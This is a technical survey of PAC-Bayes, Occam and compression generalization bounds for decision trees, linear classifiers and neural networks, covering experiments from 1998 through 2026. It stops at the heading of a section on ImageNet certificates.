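In 1998 Yoav Freund proposed that a learning algorithm should return both a hypothesis and an upper bound on its true error. Freund (2000) explains the idea in *Self bounding learning algorithms* using decision trees, which classify an email by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. The usual algorithms grow a tree by repeatedly adding the question that best separates the training examples. A uniform bound has to cover every tree the algorithm might have grown. But if one question was clearly the best at every step, almost any other sample would have led to the same tree, and the algorithm's own bound only has to cover that tree.

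Freund assumes that the learner uses the sample only to estimate proportions, such as the share of emails that contain a certain word and are spam. With high probability, all these estimates are within some tolerance of the true values. The procedure then collects every hypothesis the learner might have returned, given any combination of estimates that the tolerance allows. The final limit is the finite-class bound, with the size of this collection in place of the size of the class. Half of δ covers the chance that an estimate lies outside the tolerance.

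There are about 2.6 × 10^16 trees with seven questions arranged in three levels and chosen from 100 possible ones, so with 10,000 emails and δ = 0.05 the finite-class term is 0.045. If every chosen question beats the alternatives by a wide enough margin, the collection contains a single tree and the term is 0.014. If the margins are small, the collection may be nearly as large as the class, and the only loss compared with the finite-class bound comes from using half of δ for the estimates.

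This bound covers only the hypothesis that the algorithm returns, so a learner can't search through other trees for one with a smaller bound. Freund suggested using the bound to design algorithms instead. An algorithm could return a complex tree when the data leave little doubt about the answer to each question, even if a uniform bound would count against that tree.

Tracing every possible run can take exponentially longer than running the learner once. Freund therefore gave a faster version for algorithms that improve a hypothesis in small steps, but its bound is looser. He reported no experiments and said they were needed to find out whether the bounds would be better in practice.

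Langford and Blum's *Microchoice Bounds and Self Bounding Learning Algorithms* gave a method that is based on the Occam bound and needs less computation. It weights each hypothesis according to the sequence of choices the algorithm makes to reach it. If the algorithm makes three choices, each among ten options, the resulting hypothesis gets a weight of 1/1,000, however large the class is. Langford later tested the bound on decision trees for 13 standard problems. It was never vacuous, and on some of the smaller data sets it was tighter than a test-set bound computed from a held-out fifth of the examples.

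### A trained network with noise added

In 2001, Langford and Caruana's *(Not) Bounding the True Error* extended the same approach, computing a bound from the training data, to neural networks. They took an already trained network with two hidden units and searched for a posterior around its weights with a low PAC-Bayes bound. The title refers to the bound applying to the resulting stochastic predictor, not to the original network.

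The posterior was a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with a different amount of noise for each weight. Langford and Caruana chose each amount by varying that weight alone until training accuracy fell by a set amount, either 1 or 5 percentage points. Weights with little effect on accuracy could take a lot of noise and so added little to the KL divergence. Adding noise to all the weights at once lowered accuracy by more than the target, so they scaled all the noise down by a common factor until the total loss of accuracy matched it. The prior was a Gaussian centred on zero. They picked its width from a list fixed in advance, dividing δ among the entries.

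Langford and Caruana tried this on an artificial problem with 100 training examples and on census data with 200. The limits on the true error were not especially tight, but they were below 100%. The best earlier bound for such networks gave limits far above 100%, two to three orders of magnitude higher, and earlier bounds needed far more examples to get below 100%. On the census data, the noise raised the true error by only about half a percentage point, although they had chosen it to raise the training error by a full point.

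Langford and Caruana also checked whether the bound could show when to stop training. Longer training lowered the training error but raised the KL divergence, and on both problems the bound was lowest after the network had processed about 12,000 examples, counting repeats. The true error, estimated on a large test set, was lowest at about 6,000 examples on the artificial problem and 18,000 on the census data. They concluded that the bound "weakly predicts" the best stopping point. The evidence is weak, since there were only two problems and the bound missed the best point on both, but the earlier bound had no minimum.

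### Linear classifiers trained to lower a bound

Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2009), in *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Linear Classifiers*, trained the classifier itself to lower the bound. Their posterior was a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 around the weight vector w, and their prior was the same Gaussian around w₀. They tested three algorithms, all of which used gradient descent:

- The zero-prior algorithm set w₀ to zero and minimised the small-kl bound on all the training data.
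- The learned-prior algorithm used half of the training data to find seven candidates for w₀. It then minimised the small-kl bound on the other half, with a seventh of δ for each candidate.
- The cross-validated algorithm minimised λ·train(ρ) + ‖w‖²/2, the quantity that determines Catoni's bound when w₀ is zero. It picked λ by cross-validation, that is, by how well the resulting classifiers did on held-out parts of the training data, and not by the value of the bound.

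Germain and colleagues compared these algorithms on 19 data sets with AdaBoost, a standard method that combines many simple rules in a weighted vote. The table gives the results for four of the data sets. In each cell, the first figure is the limit from the small-kl bound with δ = 0.05, and the second is the error rate on a separate test set. The limit applies to the stochastic predictor, while the test error is for the ordinary classifier with weights w.

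| Data set | Training examples | AdaBoost | Zero-prior | Learned-prior | Cross-validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4,062 | 20.0% / 0.0% | 13.0% / 4.6% | 3.0% / 1.6% | 15.0% / 0.2% |
| Adult | 1,809 | 39.4% / 14.9% | 27.0% / 16.8% | 20.9% / 16.9% | 36.4% / 15.9% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 479 | 48.3% / 35.7% | 46.2% / 29.4% | 30.2% / 20.7% | 47.4% / 20.7% |
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 500 | 54.1% / 1.3% | 18.4% / 2.0% | 5.0% / 1.5% | 23.3% / 1.6% |

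The learned-prior algorithm had by far the lowest bounds here. As far as Germain and colleagues knew, they were the lowest anyone had obtained from training data for linear classifiers. Small data sets remained a problem. With 104 examples of sonar signals, all four bounds were above 50%.

The classifiers with the lowest error bounds did not always have the lowest test errors. Germain and colleagues compared the algorithms' test errors using Langford's test-set bound and found no statistically significant difference between any of the algorithms on 15 of the 19 data sets. On the mushroom data, AdaBoost and the cross-validated algorithm were significantly better than both algorithms that minimised the small-kl bound. Overall, the learned-prior and cross-validated algorithms were about as good as AdaBoost, and the zero-prior algorithm was generally worse.

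The work also helped explain existing methods. A support vector machine minimises almost the same expression as the cross-validated algorithm, including the term ‖w‖²/2, but replaces the average error of the noisy classifiers with a penalty that is easier to minimise. *From PAC-Bayes Bounds to KL Regularization* (2009), a second paper by members of the group, uses a simplified PAC-Bayes bound to derive the objectives of other standard methods, such as ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights. In experiments, the group's own algorithm generally did better than ridge regression and AdaBoost.

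### Does a lower bound mean a lower error?

The discussion under *The State of Tight Bounds* had raised doubts about bound minimisation before these results appeared. The reader who proposed the bound 1 + θ², which is valid for every problem but useless to minimise, asked for a "sniff test" for bounds worth minimising. The reader thought tightness couldn't be the test, because some very loose bounds had led to good algorithms. Langford replied that researchers didn't yet fully understand which bounds were sensible to minimise.

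Another commenter objected that a bound can have a different shape from the true error when both are plotted against a setting of the algorithm, such as how heavily it penalises large weights. A PAC-Bayes bound is tight where the data suit the prior and loose where they don't, so its lowest point can be at a different setting from the true error's. If the bound were too high by the same amount everywhere, both curves would have their lowest point at the same setting, and the looseness wouldn't matter. Matthias Seeger had reported at a workshop that the lowest points differed for bounds he had developed. The commenter concluded that designers should minimise an estimate of the error instead of an upper limit on it.

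Langford accepted that a constant offset would be ideal, but said that he had no idea how to achieve one, whereas he had some idea how to make bounds tight. He argued that tightness is enough. Let B(h) be a bound that is never below the true error and never more than 0.01 above it. If ĥ has the lowest bound and h* the lowest true error, then

true(ĥ) ≤ B(ĥ) ≤ B(h*) ≤ true(h*) + 0.01

The first step holds because B is an upper limit, the second because ĥ minimises it, and the third because B is tight. So the true error of ĥ is within 0.01 of the best possible, whatever form the bound takes.

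For this argument, the bound has to be tight only at h*. The minimiser's true error exceeds the best by at most B(h*) − true(h*), however loose the bound is for other hypotheses. In the earlier example, the bound 1 + θ² is at least 1 everywhere, so the argument guarantees nothing about its minimiser.

By this standard, the bounds of 2009 were still too loose for choosing a classifier reliably. On the mushroom data, Germain and colleagues used the same bound, prior and examples to calculate limits for the zero-prior and cross-validated classifiers. The zero-prior classifier had the lower limit, 13.0% against 15.0%, but the higher test error, 4.6% against 0.2%. Doubling the limits makes them valid for the ordinary classifiers, so the limit for the cross-validated classifier was 30%, almost 30 percentage points above its test error. By Langford's argument, choosing the classifier with the lower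 limit could then increase the test error by up to about 30 points. The actual increase was 4.4 points.

Langford had warned in his tutorial that a lower bound means a better worst case, but not necessarily a lower true error. He added that in many situations choosing by another criterion, such as the training error alone, gives better hypotheses, and that the hypothesis with the lowest bound can be too hard to compute.

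The last objection was that every prior gives a different PAC-Bayes bound. Langford first answered that a good prior can give a good algorithm. The commenter replied with the example of support vector machines. Their margin bound penalises the sum of the squared weights because it comes from a Gaussian prior, but a different prior gives a bound that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. The theory doesn't determine which is right for a new problem, yet people cited the margin bound as a reason to use support vector machines without asking whether the prior suited their data.

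Langford agreed that people sometimes misuse bounds in this way. He hoped only for guidance on how to balance training error against complexity, and thought the right measure of complexity could not be explained in general because it depends on the problem. The 2009 experiments gave this hope mixed support. The parameter λ sets the balance between training error and complexity, and Germain and colleagues got good classifiers by choosing λ through cross-validation.

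### The VC insurance company

People can misread the 95% even when they use a bound only to judge a model. It is the share of all possible samples on which the bound holds, and among the samples that give a particular training error, the share may be quite different. Suppose a filter has a training error of 2% and the complexity term is 0.05. The statistician Radford Neal pointed out that it doesn't follow that, given this result, the true error is at most 7% with a probability of 95%.

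Commenters on Langford's post illustrated this with an imaginary "VC insurance company". A customer brings a model and its training error, and certifies that they chose the type of model before seeing the data. The company promises to pay $1 if the error on new data exceeds the training error by more than the complexity term. Since the bound fails on at most 5% of samples, the company charges 5 cents.

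Suppose 1,000 people each take a rule that guesses at random and test it on their own sample of 20 examples. As with the coin guessers, the guarantee fails for anyone whose rule makes four errors or fewer, which happens to about six of them. If all 1,000 buy insurance against this failure, at 5 cents for a policy that pays $1, the company collects $50 and pays out about $6. But if they can see their results before buying, the 994 whose rules did badly have no reason to buy a policy. Only the other six do, so the company collects 30 cents and pays out $6.

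None of the customers lied, and the bound held for more than 99% of the samples. The company lost money because it saw only the samples on which the rules did well. A bound that holds for every hypothesis at once wouldn't have prevented the loss, because it protects against a learner who searches through hypotheses on one sample, and these customers had selected among samples.

Langford described a version of the company that would survive. It sells the policy before anyone draws the training examples, so customers have to decide before they know whether they were lucky. The 5% is then a probability over all the samples that might occur, as in the theorem.

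The probability that the guarantee fails, given the training error, depends on how common good rules are. Suppose that one customer in 100 has a rule with a true error of 10% and the rest have rules that guess at random. Among customers whose rules make four errors or fewer, the guarantee fails for about 38%. If half the customers have the good rule, it fails for only 0.6%. The bound is the same in both cases, and nobody can tell from the 20 examples which case applies. Langford replied that people want a theory that gives probabilities for the result they have without strong assumptions, and that no such theory is available. Test-set bounds can be misread in the same way, since each of these customers had a single rule fixed in advance.

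## 2016 onward: neural networks trained to lower their own bound

In 2001, Langford and Caruana computed a bound for a network with two hidden units. By 2016, image classifiers had more than a million weights, often far more than the number of training examples, yet they made few mistakes on new images. An experiment that year showed that a single complexity term for a whole class of such networks can't explain this. Researchers then returned to the 2001 approach and trained large networks to lower a PAC-Bayes bound.

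### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They then trained the same networks on the same photographs with every label replaced by a random one. Random labels are unrelated to the photographs, so a network can fit them only by memorising them.

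The networks fitted the random labels easily. Inception, which has 1.6 million weights, learned every random training label but classified only 9.8% of the test images correctly, which is about chance. Trained on the true labels, it again learned every training label and classified 85.8% of the test images correctly. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true ones. Other networks fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a network learned 95.2% of the random labels.

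This makes uniform bounds over the whole class too loose to be useful. On the random labels, Inception has a training error of zero and a true error of 90%, so a valid uniform bound needs a complexity term of at least 0.9. Neither the VC term nor the Rademacher term depends on the labels, so both are just as large for the true labels, where the gap between training and true error is only about 14 percentage points.

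*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment also counts against the idea that training reaches only a small, simple part of the class. If the networks that training can reach formed a simple class, they couldn't fit random labels, and the training error would have stayed high. The usual precautions against overfitting didn't account for the difference either. Without weight decay or randomly cropped training images, Inception's test accuracy fell only from 89.1% to 85.8%.

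Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + p weights can fit any labels on n examples with p measurements each. Every hidden unit combines the measurements in the same way, which places the examples along a line. Each unit switches on just before a different example. We can therefore set the output weights in order along the line, so that each new unit gives the next example its label without changing the outputs for earlier examples. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers per image, this takes about 103,000 weights, a small fraction of the number in Inception.

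### VC figures for real networks

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, calculated upper bounds on the VC dimension of networks trained on 55,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their smallest network with a single hidden layer had 600 hidden units and 471,000 weights, and the best known upper bound on its VC dimension was 26 million. For a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units each, the bound was 187 million.

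An upper limit alone doesn't show that the bound fails, because the VC dimension could be much lower. But the VC dimension is usually at least the number of weights, and a first layer with 72 hidden units has 56,448 weights, more than the number of images. Suppose the 600-unit network's VC dimension equalled its number of weights. By the VC formula used earlier, reducing its complexity term to 0.5 would then take about 17 million images. If the VC dimension were 26 million, it would take nearly a billion.

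Dziugaite and Roy also tried a Rademacher bound that depends on the size of the weights. During ordinary training, it became vacuous before the first pass through the data ended. A heavy penalty on the weights kept the bound below 100%, but no lower than the 50% error rate of guessing, and raised the training error to between 20% and 30%.

### Gradient descent on a PAC-Bayes bound

The PAC-Bayes term can differ between a network that has learned the true labels and one that has memorised random ones. To exploit this, Dziugaite and Roy turned MNIST into a two-way problem, with the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. Their posterior was a Gaussian centred on a weight vector w, with its own variance sᵢ for each weight. Their prior was a Gaussian with the same variance v for every weight. The KL divergence is then

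KL = ½ Σ [ (wᵢ − w₀ᵢ)²/v + sᵢ/v − 1 + ln(v/sᵢ) ]

where w₀ is the centre of the prior. Langford and Caruana had centred theirs on zero. Dziugaite and Roy used the random weights from which training starts, which are a legitimate choice because a random number generator produces them without looking at the data.

Centring the prior on the starting weights instead of zero made the bounds much lower. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves a network's predictions unchanged, so a layer of 600 units has 600! equivalent orderings. A prior centred on zero gives them all equal probability, while the posterior is concentrated around only one, which can increase the KL divergence by up to ln(600!), or about 3,240 nats. Training rarely reorders the units, so a prior centred on the starting weights already gives more probability to the ordering in the trained network.

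The procedure has two parts, and the loop that lowers the bound comes first.

1. Record the random starting weights w₀ and train the network in the ordinary way for 20 passes through the data. Use the trained weights as the starting value of w, and set each variance sᵢ to the size of its weight.
2. Draw fresh Gaussian noise, scale it by √sᵢ for each weight, and add it to w. This gives one network from the posterior.
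3. Compute this network's loss on the training images and add the PAC-Bayes complexity term. The loop uses the logistic loss, a smooth substitute that is never below the error rate.
4. Compute the gradient of the total with respect to w, the variances sᵢ and the prior variance v, and take a small step downhill.
5. Return to step 2, for 200,000 steps in all.

The prior must not depend on the data, yet step 4 adjusts v. Dziugaite and Roy used the same remedy as for Catoni's λ, restricting v to the values 0.1 × e^(−j/100), for whole numbers j, and giving each value a share of δ. At the loop's starting value of v, this adds about 12 nats, which is small compared with a KL divergence in the thousands.

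The certificate comes from a separate calculation after training.

1. Round v to a value on the list.
2. Draw 150,000 networks from the posterior and count their actual mistakes on the training images. The average is only an estimate of the posterior's training error, so replace it with an upper limit that fails with probability at most 0.01.
3. Put this limit and the KL divergence into the small-kl bound, with δ = 0.025, and solve for the true error. The result holds with a probability of at least 96.5%.

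The certificate is valid even if the optimisation loop worked badly, because the PAC-Bayes theorem holds for every posterior. Calculating the certificate separately also makes it much tighter. The loop uses the square-root bound, which has a convenient gradient but would certify an error of at most about 24.5% for the 600-unit network. The small-kl bound lowers this to 16.1% for the same posterior.

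| Hidden layers | Weights | Upper limit on VC dimension | KL divergence | Certificate | Test error, stochastic predictor | Test error, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 471,000 | 26 million | 5,144 | 16.1% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| 1,200 | 943,000 | 56 million | 5,977 | 17.9% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| 300 + 300 | 326,000 | 26 million | 5,791 | 17.0% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| 600 + 600 | 832,000 | 66 million | 6,534 | 18.6% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
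| 1,200 + 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 187 million | 8,558 | 22.3% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| 600 + 600 + 600 | 1,193,000 | 121 million | 7,861 | 20.1% | 3.2% | 1.3% |

As far as Dziugaite and Roy knew, these were the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than examples. The largest network has seven times as many weights as the smallest, but the bound rises only from 17.0% to 22.3%. All of these bounds are still several times the test error, and bounds from held-out images were about 3%.

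The 600-unit network trained on random labels had a KL divergence of 201,131 and a complexity term of 1.35, so its bound is vacuous, as it should be. But the loop also did not find the lowest bound. A posterior equal to the prior would have had a KL divergence of zero, a training error of about 50% and a bound of about 52%. The loop instead stopped at a posterior with a training error of 11%, which retained much of what the network had memorised. Gradient descent on a bound finds a low point near where it starts, and there may be much lower ones elsewhere.

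### Priors trained on part of the data

Most of the complexity term comes from the distance between the starting weights and the trained ones. A prior centred closer to the trained weights would shrink this term, and one way to find such a prior is to train on part of the data. Germain and colleagues did this for linear classifiers in 2009.

It may look like cheating, but the theorem only requires the prior to be independent of the examples in the bound. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* states the resulting formula. Split the sample into two parts, train the prior on the first, and compute the bound on the n₂ examples in the second. Once we hold the first part fixed, the prior is an ordinary fixed distribution and the n₂ examples are fresh draws, so with probability at least 1 − δ every posterior ρ satisfies

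kl( train₂(ρ) ‖ true(ρ) ) ≤ ( KL(ρ‖π₁) + ln(2√n₂/δ) ) / n₂

where π₁ is the trained prior and train₂ is the training error on the second part, as in *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021). The bound holds for every posterior at once, so the learner may use both parts of the data to find one. The price is that n₂ is smaller than n.

*On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) showed that a prior based on part of the sample can beat even the average posterior, which is the best prior that ignores the sample. In the paper's example, a linear classifier learns from 100 examples whose measurements are mostly noise. The first example gets a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, which imitates training with shrinking steps. The final weights therefore contain mostly the noise of the first few examples, which a prior chosen without the data cannot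 match. The first 24 examples contribute 98% of the variance of this noise. With a prior based on those 24, the KL divergence is small and the expected bound is about 15%, whereas with the average posterior as the prior, the bound is vacuous.

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, applied trained priors to all ten MNIST digits and to CIFAR-10. They also replaced the square-root bound in the training loop with one that is tighter whenever the true error is below 25%:

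true(ρ) ≤ ( √(train(ρ) + K/2) + √(K/2) )²

Here K = (KL + ln(2√n/δ))/n, the right-hand side of the small-kl bound. With a training error of 2% and K = 0.0015, this limit is 2.9%, compared with 4.7% from the square-root bound. The table gives their results with this objective. The prior column shows the test error of the network at the prior's centre, before any training of the posterior.

| Network and data | Prior | Certificate | Test error, stochastic predictor | Test error, prior | Test error, ordinary training |
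|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | random | 31.6% | 9.2% | 87.9% | 1.5% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | trained on 50% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | random | 21.7% | 5.1% | 94.8% | 0.9% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | trained on 50% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 15 layers, CIFAR-10 | trained on 50% | 21.7% | 16.7% | 16.9% | 14.1% |
| 15 layers, CIFAR-10 | trained on 70% | 18.1% | 14.6% | 14.9% | 14.1% |

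Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues chose settings such as the step size by comparing the certificates they produced, so strictly speaking each combination of settings needs its own share of δ. Splitting δ this way makes little difference, since even 42 million combinations would add less than 0.0006 to K.

### How much of the gain comes from the prior

On MNIST, training the prior cut the fully connected network's certificate from 31.6% to 2.8% and the KL divergence from about 8,300 nats to about 30. Nearly all the learning happened in this step, since the prior's centre already had a test error of 2.0% and training the posterior on all the data did not change it.

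When the posterior barely moves from the prior, a test-set bound on the prior's centre is a natural alternative to the PAC-Bayes certificate. The prior was not trained on the second part of the data, so those images can serve as its test set. If its error rate on them is the same as on the official test images, a test-set bound at the same 96.5% confidence gives 2.2% for the fully connected network, 1.2% for the convolutional one, and 15.7% for the 15-layer network with a prior trained on 70% of the data. All three are lower than the corresponding PAC-Bayes certificates.

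García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, make this objection more strongly. They say that on harder problems such as CIFAR-10, using a trained prior amounts to an ordinary split into training and test data with PAC-Bayes added on top, and that the posterior performs no better than the prior. This slightly overstates the case. With a 9-layer network and a prior trained on half of CIFAR-10, one of the objectives that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tested lowered the test error from 25.2% to 23.1%. But this larger improvement came with a looser guarantee, as the certificate for that posterior was 37.3%.

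Dziugaite and colleagues accept that anyone who only wants the lowest bound should train on most of the data and hold out a small part for a test-set bound. They use trained priors instead to study which properties of the data and the training procedure make the gap small. A held-out test set doesn't help with this, because "it merely certifies that a learned classifier generalizes".

### Certificates against test-set bounds on small samples

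PAC-Bayes has its best chance of beating bounds computed from held-out examples when data are scarce, because holding out examples then harms training most. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, tested it under favourable conditions. They generated 80,000 small classification problems with one measurement per example, and used them to tune the priors, the learning algorithms and the form of the bound. They then compared the average bounds on new problems with 30 examples each.

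The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than the Chernoff test-set bound, a common approximation based on the small kl. The exact binomial test-set bound, with 12 examples for training and 18 for testing, was tighter than all of them. But the predictor it certified had about twice the true error of the PAC-Bayes predictor that used the same split.

Foong and colleagues also found a reason why PAC-Bayes falls short. They proved that the standard method of proof cannot, on average, give a tighter bound than the small-kl bound without its ln(2√n) term. When the posterior equals the prior, the bound without that term is the Chernoff bound, which is looser than the binomial bound. Suppose a predictor makes one mistake on 18 examples and δ is 0.1. The binomial bound gives 20%, the Chernoff bound 24%, and the full small-kl bound 35%, even with a KL divergence of zero. These differences almost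 disappear on large samples.

In *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) reached a conclusion more favourable to PAC-Bayes bounds, using four real data sets with 3,751 to 11,183 examples. They compared PAC-Bayes bounds for networks that used all the data for both training and certification with two test-set bounds for ordinary networks, with 10% of the data held out for testing. On the full data sets, the PAC-Bayes and test-set bounds were similar. When the researchers discarded at least three quarters of the data, the PAC-Bayes bounds were clearly lower than both test-set bounds. For two data sets cut to 75 and 92 examples, the test-set bounds were between 70% and 80%, while the PAC-Bayes bounds were below 50% on the first and 20% on the second.

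Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Foong and colleagues mainly to the different training methods and data. Holding out only 10% of the data to test the ordinary network probably matters as well. That leaves about nine test examples out of 92, and even a network that gets all nine right has a binomial upper bound of 31% on its error rate. The PAC-Bayes runs used between 20% and 50% of the data for the certificate. If half the data had been held out for the ordinary network too, a perfect score on 46 test examples would have given a bound of 7%, although the network would have had less training data. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report similar results with 20% held out, but Foong and colleagues made the fairer comparison because they tried a wide range of splits for both methods.

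### Does lowering the bound give a better predictor?

In these experiments, training a network to lower its bound usually gave a higher test error than ordinary training. Dziugaite and Roy's stochastic networks made about twice as many test errors as the ordinary networks they started from. With a random prior, the fully connected network of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had a test error of 9.2%, compared with 1.5% for ordinary training. Trained priors almost eliminated the difference, largely because most of the training then didn't involve minimising the bound. The ResNet that Dziugaite and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a trained prior had a certificate of about 23% and an error of about 20%, compared with an error of 16% for ordinary training.

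The main cause is that the KL divergence dominates the objective, which keeps the posterior close to the prior. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues checked this by multiplying the KL divergence by a small factor during training, but not when computing the certificate. For the convolutional network with a random prior, the test error fell from 5.1% to 3.1%, and the certificate rose from 21.7% to 28.2%.

Part of the excess penalty comes from the approximation in the training loop. We can see how much by differentiating the small-kl bound itself, as García-Pérez and colleagues do. Let q be the training error and p the resulting limit on the true error, so that kl(q‖p) = K. Then

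∂p/∂K = 1 / ( (1 − q)/(1 − p) − q/p )

∂p/∂q = ∂p/∂K × ( ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) − ln(q/p) )

For Dziugaite and Roy's 600-unit network, q is 0.028 and p is 0.161. At these values, an extra percentage point of training error raises the certificate by 1.9 points, and an increase of 0.01 in K raises it by 1.0 point. The same changes raise the square-root bound by 1.0 and 1.2 points. The training loop therefore penalised the KL divergence, relative to training error, more than twice as heavily as the certificate did.

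A weaker penalty is not always better, however. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, studied what happens when some labels are wrong. They analyse a learner that picks the posterior with the lowest value of

n × H(train(ρ)) + c × KL(ρ‖π)

where H is the binary entropy, which rises from 0 bits for a training error of zero to 1 bit for a training error of 50%, and c sets the strength of the penalty. With c = 1, the rule corresponds to Bayesian prediction with a noise level estimated from the data.

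Suppose some posterior close to the prior has a true error of 10%, because 10% of the labels are wrong. With c = 1, Zhu and colleagues prove that the learner's true error can stay as high as 1 − 2^(−H(0.1)), or about 28%, however much data it gets. The learner keeps fitting noise because the penalty is too weak. With c = 0.5 the worst case is 48%, and as c approaches zero it approaches 100%. If c grows with the sample size n, but more slowly than n/ln n, the learner's error falls to 10%. The best growth rate is roughly √n. If c grows faster than n, the learner stays so close to the prior that it hardly learns from the data.

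Minimising the square-root bound leads to a similar rate automatically. Each extra nat of KL divergence raises the bound by as much as 1/(4C) extra training mistakes would, where C is the complexity term. With a KL divergence of 50 and δ = 0.05, that is 4.6 mistakes for 10,000 examples and 45 for a million, so the penalty grows almost as fast as √n. This penalty protects the learner when labels are noisy. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have few wrong labels, which may be why a weaker penalty helped there. The theorems concern the worst case, and Zhu and colleagues report no experiments with networks, so it is still unclear how much this protection helps in practice.

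Bounds have been more useful for choosing between trained networks than for training them. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained more than 600 versions of a convolutional network with different settings on a tenth of MNIST. Networks with lower certificates generally had lower test errors, although the relationship was weaker among the poorer networks. The researchers could therefore use the certificates to tune the settings without a validation set.

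### Where certificates stood in late 2025

In October 2025, García-Pérez and colleagues reported error bounds of 31.5% on MNIST and about 74% on CIFAR-10, using priors that don't depend on data. Both bounds are non-vacuous, since random guessing gives 90% error, but they are far above the error rates of good classifiers. The MNIST bound is only slightly better than the 31.6% that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reached with a similar network in 2020, although García-Pérez and colleagues got 42.5% with their own version of the older training objective.

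García-Pérez and colleagues call their CIFAR-10 bounds the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks. This can be true only for priors that use no data, because bounds with trained priors had reached 16.7% by 2020. The 2025 figure of 74% comes from a small four-layer network with 9,946 weights. Networks with nine or more layers gave vacuous bounds, and for the larger models the KL divergence went to zero, which means that the posterior stayed effectively the same as the prior.

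Certifying a true error of 5% on MNIST from a training error of 2% on 60,000 images with the small-kl bound requires a KL divergence of at most about 720 nats. The fully connected network with a random prior had a KL divergence of about 8,300 nats, even though its training error was nearly 10%. As McAllester's analysis of the best posterior suggested, a good guarantee needs a prior that already gives enough probability to networks that fit the data well. A Gaussian around random starting weights evidently gives them very little, at least in any region that a Gaussian posterior can cover.

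García-Pérez and colleagues blame the number of weights. The KL divergence adds up a contribution from every weight, although a trained network seems to depend on far fewer independent directions. The evidence for this is mixed. Dziugaite and Roy's certificates rose only slowly with network size, and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, using trained priors, found that the KL divergence generally fell as they added layers.

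### From a stochastic predictor to one network

All these certificates apply to the stochastic predictor. The natural choice for a single fixed network is the one at the centre of the posterior, which usually has a lower error. For the fully connected MNIST network with a random prior, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues measured a test error of 5.6% at the centre and 9.2% for the stochastic predictor. But the certificate doesn't cover the central network, because that network can in principle have a higher error than its noisy copies.

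One can transfer the guarantee to the network without noise by making the noise so small that it hardly ever changes a prediction. But cutting the noise in both distributions to a tenth makes the part of the KL divergence that comes from the distance between them 100 times larger. A contribution of 5,000 nats becomes 500,000, which makes the bound vacuous with 55,000 images. Dziugaite and colleagues observe that most attempts to get non-vacuous bounds for ordinarily trained networks fail at this step.

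Another option is to predict by a vote over the whole posterior. Twice the certificate bounds the error of this vote, which gives a limit of 3.1% for the convolutional MNIST network with a trained prior. Voting is slower than using a single network because it has to include many.

The last option is a disintegrated bound, like Catoni's for a single draw from the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw of a network h,

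kl( train(h) ‖ true(h) ) ≤ ( ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

Like the proof of the ordinary bound, this one starts with the average of e^(n·kl) over the prior. The expected value of this average over samples is at most 2√n. If we instead draw h from the posterior and multiply each value by π(h)/ρ(h), the average is no larger. We then apply Markov's inequality to the sample and the draw together, and take logarithms to get the bound. Treating them together requires a fixed rule that turns each sample into a posterior, so the bound covers only one learning procedure at a time.

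For large networks, keeping a single draw from the posterior loosens the bound only slightly. If no weight has more noise in the posterior than in the prior, the standard deviation of ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) around its average, the KL divergence, is at most √(2 × KL). For the 600-unit network with a KL divergence of 5,144, that is about 101 nats. A draw two standard deviations above the average, with a typical training error of 2.8%, would get a bound of about 16.5% instead of 16.1%. The guarantee then applies to a fixed network that gives the same answer every time, but a typical draw still makes about twice as many test errors as the network produced by ordinary training.

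## 2018 onward: compression bounds for large networks and language models

Compression is an alternative to Gaussian priors centred on random starting weights. Engineers could already compress trained networks into smaller files, often with little loss of accuracy. The Occam bound has a small complexity term for any hypothesis with a short code.

### From file size to complexity term

Suppose that the designer fixes a decoder before seeing the data. The decoder is a program that turns a string of bits into a network, and it may contain the architecture, the random starting weights and anything else that doesn't depend on the sample. A network with a file of L bits then has a weight of 2^(−L) and a KL divergence of L ln 2, and the Occam bound is

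true(h) ≤ train(h) + √( ( L ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / (2n) )

apart from a few bits that tell the decoder where the file ends.

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a file of 1,000 bits gives a complexity term of 0.08, and a file of 10,000 bits gives 0.26. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula. A network with a million weights, stored at 32 bits each, has a term of about 15, but the term drops to 0.08 if the decoder can rebuild the same network from 1,000 bits.

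### A certificate for ImageNet

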